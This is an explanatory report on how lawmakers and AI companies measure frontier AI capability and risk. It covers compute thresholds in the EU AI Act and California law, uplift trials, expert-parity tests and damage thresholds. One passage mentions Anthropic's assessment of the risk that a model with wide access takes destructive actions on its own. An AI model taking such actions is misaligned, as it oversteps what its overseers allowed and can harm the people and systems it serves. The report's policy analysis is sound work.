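# Yardsticks used to express AI capability and risk to policymakers

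## What are the yardsticks, and what is each meant to measure?

Governments that want to regulate powerful artificial intelligence have to state how powerful a given system is and how much harm it could do. There is no agreed unit for either, so lawmakers, regulators and AI companies use five proxies: how much computation went into building the system, how similar it is to a system people already know, how its results compare with those of human experts, how much it helps someone who lacks expertise, and how many deaths or how much financial loss an accident or attack might cause. These yardsticks now appear in statutes, government test reports and the safety rules that AI companies publish.

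The systems being measured are general-purpose models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains a model by running it on a large body of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 overview from the Center for Data Innovation, lists three American states whose laws use the term more narrowly, for a model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation.

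### One model, five descriptions

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published test results for Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided to give the model only to a small number of partners for cyber defense. People have since applied all five yardsticks to the model.

Training compute is the figure with the least evidence behind it. It is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, that a developer uses to train a model. Each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP, a 1 followed by 27 zeros, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's jump in ability, quotes his guess for lack of a reliable estimate.

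*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) offers an example that makes numbers of this size easier to picture. One NVIDIA A100, a chip used for training, can carry out 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 of these chips a year. Each increase of one in the exponent is a tenfold increase, usually called an *order of magnitude*. So 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times as much computation as 10²⁵ and costs roughly ten times as much, though the two numbers look similar on the page.

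Anthropic described the model as "significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6", the strongest model in the company's previous risk report. Readers can learn a good deal from this comparison if they have used Opus 4.6, but almost nothing otherwise.

Mythos Preview scored 0.574 out of 1 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics also tested the model on predicting and designing RNA sequences. The model's average score was in the top quarter compared with the 57 specialists Dyno had tested since 2018, though below the best of them.

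*Uplift* means the change in what people achieve with a model compared with what they achieve without it. Anthropic worries here about people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its trial, however, tested biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise, who had 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the ten with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training. Two months later, it treated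 the successor, Mythos 5, as having that capability.

The damage yardstick, given in a footnote, sets a threshold for catastrophic risk. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic defines such a risk as one that could cause, among other things, more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. In its own voluntary policy, the company reserves the term for larger risks, such as existential threats. Nobody scored Mythos Preview against the regulatory threshold the way they scored its virology. The threshold defines which disasters count as catastrophic but doesn't measure how likely the model makes them.

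Officials who each received a different one of these descriptions would probably not be equally alarmed. One might read about a number with 27 zeros, another about an AI system that more than doubles experts' score in virology, and a third about a tool whose users still made four ruinous mistakes in a lab procedure. Psychologists call it a *framing effect* when people judge the same facts differently because the words or units differ. An *anchor* is a number people see early that pulls their later estimates or choices toward it, as an asking price does in haggling. The problem with AI goes beyond framing, because the five descriptions concern different facts.

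### From computation to harm

The yardsticks measure different points on a chain that runs from computation to harm. Computation produces a model with certain capabilities, which evaluators gauge by comparing the model with other models or with people. These capabilities change what users can do, and some users, able to do more than before, cause deaths or losses. Policymakers care most about that harm but mostly measure something nearer the start of the chain. They use it as a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Inferring harm from a proxy requires an assumption at each step between the two.

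Heim and Koessler link training compute to capability in two steps. First, regularities that researchers have found, known as scaling laws, tie training compute to *loss*, a measure of the error a model makes in predicting data. Second, lower loss usually, but not always, goes with greater ability at tasks people care about. Inferring capability from compute also assumes that developers are about equally good at turning computation into ability, and they are not. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some people suspect that it lacked improvements in method that rival labs had made. Computation after training matters too, since a model can work longer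 on each answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that policymakers who leave this out risk underestimating a model's real-world impact.

Capability yardsticks use a few test scores to represent a wide range of work. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed the Chinese model level with GPT-5.2 overall but level with the newer Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. An official who heard only one of those comparisons would have been wrong about the other. The result also depends on which tests are used. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, whereas the developer's own tests had put it beside models two months old.

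Inferring uplift from capability assumes that a person can draw out the model's ability and tell good advice from bad. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it helped most in fields the user knew least about. One cautioned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

Whether uplift leads to harm also depends on intent, materials, practical skill and the target's defenses. Anthropic stresses that a significant gap would remain between even a perfect written procedure and carrying it out. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays skeptics' argument about a similar gap in hacking, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare events, but it is still a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast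 of damage.

Anthropic separately assesses the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive systems takes destructive actions on its own. Uplift figures don't measure this risk, because the harm wouldn't come through a user. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers record such assumptions in risk models, which map the pathways from risk factors to harm. It defines risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. American aviation guidance, for instance, limits the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight to one in a billion per flight hour. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion specifies severity but not likelihood. The paper also describes a trade-off between measures. Training compute is easy to measure but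 is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities track risk better but take more work to test. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal but are still too unreliable. The paper advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes much the same view of capability, but adds that capability thresholds alone may miss how people come to use a system after release.

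### Where to draw the line

A yardstick gains legal force when a law sets a threshold on it. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with a threshold of $100 million in training cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts that Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". That same month he commissioned a study from three scholars, which came out in June 2025 and was the fullest official treatment of the question so far.

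*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Those who exceed the value face more regulatory scrutiny. Other fields have many such rules. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead.

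Lead is itself the poison and a laboratory can measure it, but AI has no comparable quantity that is both the source of harm and easy to measure. Bommasani and colleagues write that useful thresholds must therefore "strike pragmatic compromises" between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured in practice. They add that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. A model just under 10²⁶ FLOP and another just over it may be alike in every way that matters.

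One proposed scheme groups the yardsticks lawmakers can use to set thresholds into four kinds: the developer (such as its number of employees), cost (including training compute), the model (such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities) and impact (chiefly how many people or businesses use the model). Its default is to match the yardstick to the rule's purpose, such as staff or revenue for a law that aims to spare start-ups, or test results for one that aims to prevent misuse. Policymakers have often instead used training compute, a measure of cost, as a proxy for capability, misuse and downstream harm together.

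Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it works best as an easy-to-apply first filter. They reject headcount as a general criterion because small firms such as DeepSeek can build hugely influential models. They consider risk evaluations and impact measures promising but leave open which evaluations deserve trust. They also recommend that lawmakers keep the power to replace whichever metric they choose, as well as to update its threshold value. The draft drew more than 60 submissions. Those that addressed compute thresholds all agreed that the thresholds had significant flaws, but some considered them necessary while others wanted the draft to dismiss them more firmly.

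### Five tests

Bommasani and colleagues consider when a quantity can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, also want a definition to track risk, be hard to circumvent, and be clear and flexible. Most of these criteria can be reduced to five tests.

*Validity* is how closely a figure tracks what one cares about. Compute has the lowest validity, because linking it to harm depends on every assumption in the chain. Expert comparisons fall somewhere in the middle. A virology exam is closer to weapons work than a FLOP count is, but it still measures exam performance rather than the work itself.

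*Measurability before the fact* gives roughly the reverse order. A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up its budget. Test scores require an existing model, an uplift trial requires both a model and volunteers, and deaths can be counted only after they occur. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this timing has legal consequences, because a government can hardly demand care over training data from a developer that learns only after release that the law applies to it.

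*Verifiability by outsiders* depends on disclosure as much as on the unit. A firm that rents out computing power could confirm how much a customer used, but developers often publish too little for a direct calculation. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* fills many of the gaps by inferring compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. The compute figure that lawmakers use as a proxy for capability may therefore itself be estimated from capability. Human trials raise the separate problem of sample size. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the expert evaluations behind a later Anthropic model may have involved fewer than ten people, and only three on chemical weapons.

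Fixed numbers have poor *durability* in a fast-moving field. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about tenfold every 17 months. Better methods also let smaller training runs reach the same ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the size of a training run as an acceptable proxy for danger today but questions whether it will remain sufficient, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes compute alone as an increasingly limited proxy. Comparisons with named models become outdated even faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview before the end of that month.

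FLOP does badly on *intelligibility to a non-specialist*. Even *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy paper on this subject, defines the unit as floating-point operations per second, which is a speed, rather than a total number of operations. The difference can matter in law, because the 2023 US executive order set one threshold for the total operations used in training and another for the capacity per second of computing clusters. Policymakers already understand deaths and dollars, but that familiarity may lead them to trust such figures more than the underlying estimates justify.

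| Yardstick | Question it bears on | One real use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much computation went into the model? | EU law presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP (Center for Data Innovation) |
| Named-model equivalence | Which known model does it resemble? | CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5 |
| Expert parity | Does it do a stated task as well as qualified people? | Anthropic treats a virology score at or above the expert average of 0.221 as notable |
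| Uplift | What can people do with it that they could not do before? | Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training toward known weapons |
| Damage threshold | How large a disaster counts as catastrophic? | Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion, for regulatory compliance |

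## How does training compute become a legal threshold?

Before a law can attach duties to a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, developers need a way to work out whether a model will exceed it. They estimate the total number of operations from either the model's design or the chips used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods with worked examples. The guidelines explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

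### Two estimates of the same training run

The design method needs two facts: how many parameters the model has (P) and how many tokens of data the developer trained it on (D). A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training compute, C, is then roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For every token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That makes six. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the sum is

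6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ in American laws.

Model size and data count equally in this formula, so a small model trained on enough data can have a large total. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another with six times as many parameters, but trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10²². The Commission gives this as a reason to use compute, since one threshold can replace separate ones for size and data. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, using the full parameter count would overstate the total.

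The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose the developer of the model above used 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, for 70 days at 40 percent utilization. The result is again about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

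Utilization is the hardest of the four to know in advance, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The Commission assumed 50 percent in its own examples and allows an overall error of 30 percent of the reported estimate. A developer that assumes 50 percent when its chips run at 35 percent reaches that limit from this error alone. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵, using the two significant figures the Commission asks for, the true total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. An error of this size is harmless for a model far above the threshold, but a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ could actually be over it.

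### What goes into the total

Most of the arithmetic usually happens in *pre-training*, the long first run on a very large body of data. Developers then improve the model through *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that scores well. Whoever writes the rule decides whether computation in these later stages counts toward the threshold.

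Heim and Koessler would leave compute used after pre-training out of the threshold. They see no empirical basis for a threshold on the combined total, because the scaling laws that connect compute with performance describe pre-training. They say fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, so the compute would have to be measured repeatedly. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

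Lawmakers have instead chosen to count computation beyond pre-training. The preamble to the AI Act includes all computation intended to enhance a model's capabilities before release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers usually called SB 53, expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's point about size was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on how developers divide their compute, and a developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning would escape a threshold that counted only pre-training. Even a modest share can decide a close case, since adding 14 percent to a pre-training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations brings the total above 10²⁶.

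The European Commission counts the computation used to generate *synthetic data*, which is training material that a model has written, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the 100 to find the 10. The Commission doesn't count safety tests, failed experiments that only teach the staff something, or the training of separate scoring models that guide reinforcement learning.

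The Commission also leaves out the computation used to train the parent model in *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A company could therefore use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 5 × 10²⁴ to distill it into a small one, and the small model would be at half the EU threshold even though much of its ability came from the larger run. The company would have separate duties for the parent model if it put that model on the EU market.

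### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

A model is *open-weight* if its developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download. Suppose a software company downloads the 405-billion-parameter model above and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of legal documents. By the first formula, that takes about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original run. If the original 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP also counted toward the company's total, the EU would require it to do the same safety work as the original developer.

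The European Commission avoids this with a relative test. The company becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would take 5.2 trillion tokens. The test is relative because training on the same data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed amount would have treated the two differently. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original compute, the test for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission admits that few modifications reach these levels today. A company whose modification did would take on the full duties for a model with systemic risk, including notification.

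California's SB 53 counts both the original training run and later modifications toward the compute total for a *frontier model*. It defines a *frontier developer* as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that slightly fine-tunes a model another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations therefore has a frontier model but, on the most natural reading, is not a frontier developer.

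That wording appears to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 5 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much itself, so neither seems to be a frontier developer. Under the EU guidelines, the second company would become the provider because it added far more than a third of the original model's training compute.

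California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. In the version that a State Assembly committee analyzed, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, whatever the size of the original training run.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defense of using compute in law despite the many choices involved in counting it. They defend it only as a first filter, arguing that a regulator needs a cheap way to find the few models that deserve closer scrutiny. That scrutiny, mainly tests of what a model can do, should then determine which safeguards each model needs.

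Heim and Koessler see two advantages in using compute for that first step, besides the fact that it can be estimated early and checked by outsiders. One is that compute is hard to game, because a developer that trains with less to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. Better training methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress in the field rather than evasion. The other is that compute tracks cost. Universities and small firms can't afford to reach a high threshold, so they don't need a separate exemption.

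Measures closer to risk than training compute include capability tests, direct risk estimates and *effective compute*, which adjusts the raw total for improvements in training methods. The number of users could also serve as a threshold, but it is unknown before release. Heim and Koessler would add such measures at later stages, or use them alongside compute if the link between compute and capability weakens.

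They want a compute threshold to let regulators see what is being built and to make developers spend enough on understanding the risks. They would also let it trigger precautionary safeguards, provided that developers can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. They think most AI regulation should not depend on compute at all, since a hiring tool, for example, can discriminate however little computation went into it.

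Heim and Koessler's defense of compute thresholds is persuasive for notification and testing duties, where a false alarm means some paperwork and evaluation time for a developer. It gives much less support to a ban or licensing rule based on compute alone, which they do not ask for. It also doesn't settle where the threshold should be. They write that the risk from models at different levels of compute is highly uncertain, and they are unsure whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models above it are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it, and so would cheaper computing, which brings smaller firms into scope.

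### The numbers in law

Four texts show how lawmakers have used compute thresholds. The SB 1047 entry is based on the committee version, which legislators amended before the final vote.

| Law | Compute threshold | What crossing it triggers | Revenue or cost test | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | None | The Commission, by delegated act |
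| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's parameters and share safety test results | None | The Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or at least 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune a covered model | Status as a "covered model", subject to rules meant to prevent catastrophic harm | Training cost above $100 million | A new state Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
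| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Public report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk summaries | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

Laws modeled on California's take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act originally had a dollar threshold as well as a compute threshold, according to MultiState's "California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047" (2025). As amended, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent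 audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

Officials explained the thresholds mainly by pointing to the state of the market. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, says the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, meaning those at least as capable as the best so far. The Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. Supporters of SB 53 gave a similar reason for 10²⁶ in a statement included in a bill analysis for the California Legislature, which describes the companies above that threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models.

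Both explanations concern which developers lead the field and can afford to stay there, and neither derives the number from an estimate of how dangerous a model becomes at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The tenfold gap between the European and US thresholds also represents only about 17 months of growth in training compute at the rate Epoch AI has estimated.

The dollar tests matter because compute gets cheaper. SB 1047 priced a training run at average cloud rates when training began, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would have fallen outside the law once it cost less than $100 million. Under SB 53, a fall in the cost of compute does not exempt a run. The test is instead the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, and a developer below $500 million has only the lighter duties. The penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier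 developers, meaning those above that threshold. A start-up with almost no sales that spent investors' money on an enormous training run would have to publish a report but could not be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

The EU also uses a lower compute figure to help decide whether a model is *general-purpose*. Providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties even without a finding of systemic risk. The European Commission sets the figure at 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and applies it to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The figure is only an indication, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be.

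### Presumption and definition

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish, the Act uses training compute as evidence. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities, but the developer can rebut this presumption.

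A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may learn this before training begins, because companies reserve their chips in advance. When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. Pointing to safeguards does not support the argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

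An exception should become easier to justify as the field advances, because the comparison is with the best models of the day. A model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have had no case for an exception when it was among the strongest in the world, but a fair case two years later. The Commission says that it does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of capability, and that it will consider how far a model exceeds the compute threshold.

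The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as subject to the rules if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include test results and the number of users.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can dispute the operation count, but showing that the model performs poorly does not exempt it. A highly capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law, and no official has the power to include it. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in the bill, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

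The difference makes sense given the consequences of crossing each threshold. In Europe, a developer has to assess and reduce risks continuously and loses the exemptions for open-source models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers facing these obligations and fines need a way to contest a crude measure, and the EU's AI Office has the staff to hear their objections.

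SB 53 requires less. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", and a smaller developer wrongly covered by it must publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. A hearing on the model's capabilities could cost more than complying. Large developers must publish frameworks describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar sequence, with compute assessed first and capability second, but under SB 53 the company assesses capability itself.

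A fixed definition needs more updating than a presumption, because no one can correct its mistakes case by case. Yet the EU, which uses a presumption, has the quicker procedure for making changes. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure or add other indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust the law's scope. The final version only lets the Department of Technology make recommendations, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training if a new definition would cover them, how simple the test would be, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

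## How well do compute thresholds pick out risky models?

Like a medical screening test, a compute threshold can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones.

Nobody can calculate how often a compute threshold flags harmless models or misses dangerous ones, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models to check it against. The evidence consists mostly of counts of models above each threshold and comparisons between models on either side of it.

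Two models released in 2024 suggest that a compute threshold can include a weaker model while missing a stronger one. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, almost four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 solved 90.2 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 73.8 percent for Llama. Mathematics is a poor measure of danger, but the comparison is relevant because the EU threshold is meant to identify the most capable models.

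### How many models the thresholds will capture

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast uses 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Kumar and Manning first estimate all the computation that AI work will use. They assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates. An analysis of chip supply and data center construction implied 3.4-fold growth, while total training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they acknowledge is subjective. They also assume that training models for release takes 40 percent of the computation in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, and the rest goes to other uses, such as running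 models and doing research experiments.

The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90 percent of that compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Kumar and Manning assume that similar patterns will continue. They draw simulated models of each size until the compute for that size runs out, then count how many exceed each threshold.

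| Threshold | Epoch AI's estimate, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 models | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 models | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

Fewer models exceed the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but their number grows faster. If it rose from 2 to 81 at a steady percentage rate, it would reach 30 around the end of 2027. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore keep the regulator's list short for less than three years.

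Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which captures every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it captures a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35.

These forecasts only approximate the number of models each law will cover. Some of the models counted may not be covered, since some will be available only in China and image and video generators may fall outside the EU rules, but companies that modify existing models may add to the total. The database also leaves out models that are neither influential nor expensive, so the medians are probably somewhat low.

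A large count does not prove that a threshold captures too many models. If most of the 165 models could do serious harm, a regulator would want all of them on the list. The count also exaggerates the burden where duties fall on companies, since a developer with ten models above the threshold can write one safety framework for all of them.

### What the thresholds miss

Models below a threshold can become dangerous through better training methods, distillation, or heavier computation when people use them.

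Improvement in training methods is usually called *algorithmic progress*. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. They measured performance by how well models predict text, so the rate for a dangerous skill such as finding software flaws could be quite different.

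*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) measured the effect of distillation by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and scored 47.0 percent on a difficult mathematics exam. The other was fine-tuned on examples written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model and scored 72.6 percent. According to the paper, reinforcement learning on this scale takes enormous computing power, so the stronger version was the one that needed less extra training. A compute total that leaves out the larger model's training, as the European Commission's does, would rank the weaker version higher.

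A distilled model is generally less capable than the model it learned from, so if the larger model is above the threshold, regulators may already know what the smaller one could do. They would still have no authority over a small company that distilled the larger model's abilities without its safeguards.

Training compute totals exclude the computation a model uses when it answers questions. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent with a limited budget and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. The gain was modest for the extra expense, but it required no change in training compute. Users with enough money can therefore get more from a model than a regulator would expect from its training run.

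### How a fixed number ages

Algorithmic progress steadily lowers the compute needed for any given ability. If that requirement halves every eight months, a model that takes C operations to train today can be matched after m months with

C × (1/2)^(m/8)

The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train when a law is passed. The last column shows what the size of the largest training run would be if it also started at 10²⁶ operations and grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated for frontier language models.

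| Years after the law | Compute needed for the same ability | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

At this rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 27 months, though across the interval that Ho and colleagues give, it could take as little as 17 months or almost four years. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations when California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 would now take about 3 × 10²⁵, well below the law's threshold.

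Because the two columns move in opposite directions, after two years a fixed threshold misses some models as capable as those it was meant to catch and captures others that are far behind the leaders. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold about eightfold to keep catching the original level of ability, but raise it 25-fold to keep it the same distance from the largest training run.

Whether to lower or raise a compute threshold depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent, a choice that people debating the "right" number often skip. The knowledge needed to make a known pathogen stays the same from year to year, so a model that can supply it remains dangerous even after better models appear. This is a reason to lower the threshold. Other risks come from new abilities that nobody has tested or prepared for. These are most likely to appear in the strongest models, which is a reason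 to raise it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The calculation above depends on general trends, because developers usually keep the compute used to train their models secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed some information about Anthropic's. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses and that many recent gains have come from better algorithms.

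He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. If he is right, the halving time will be shorter than eight months, and fixed thresholds will become outdated sooner than the table indicates.

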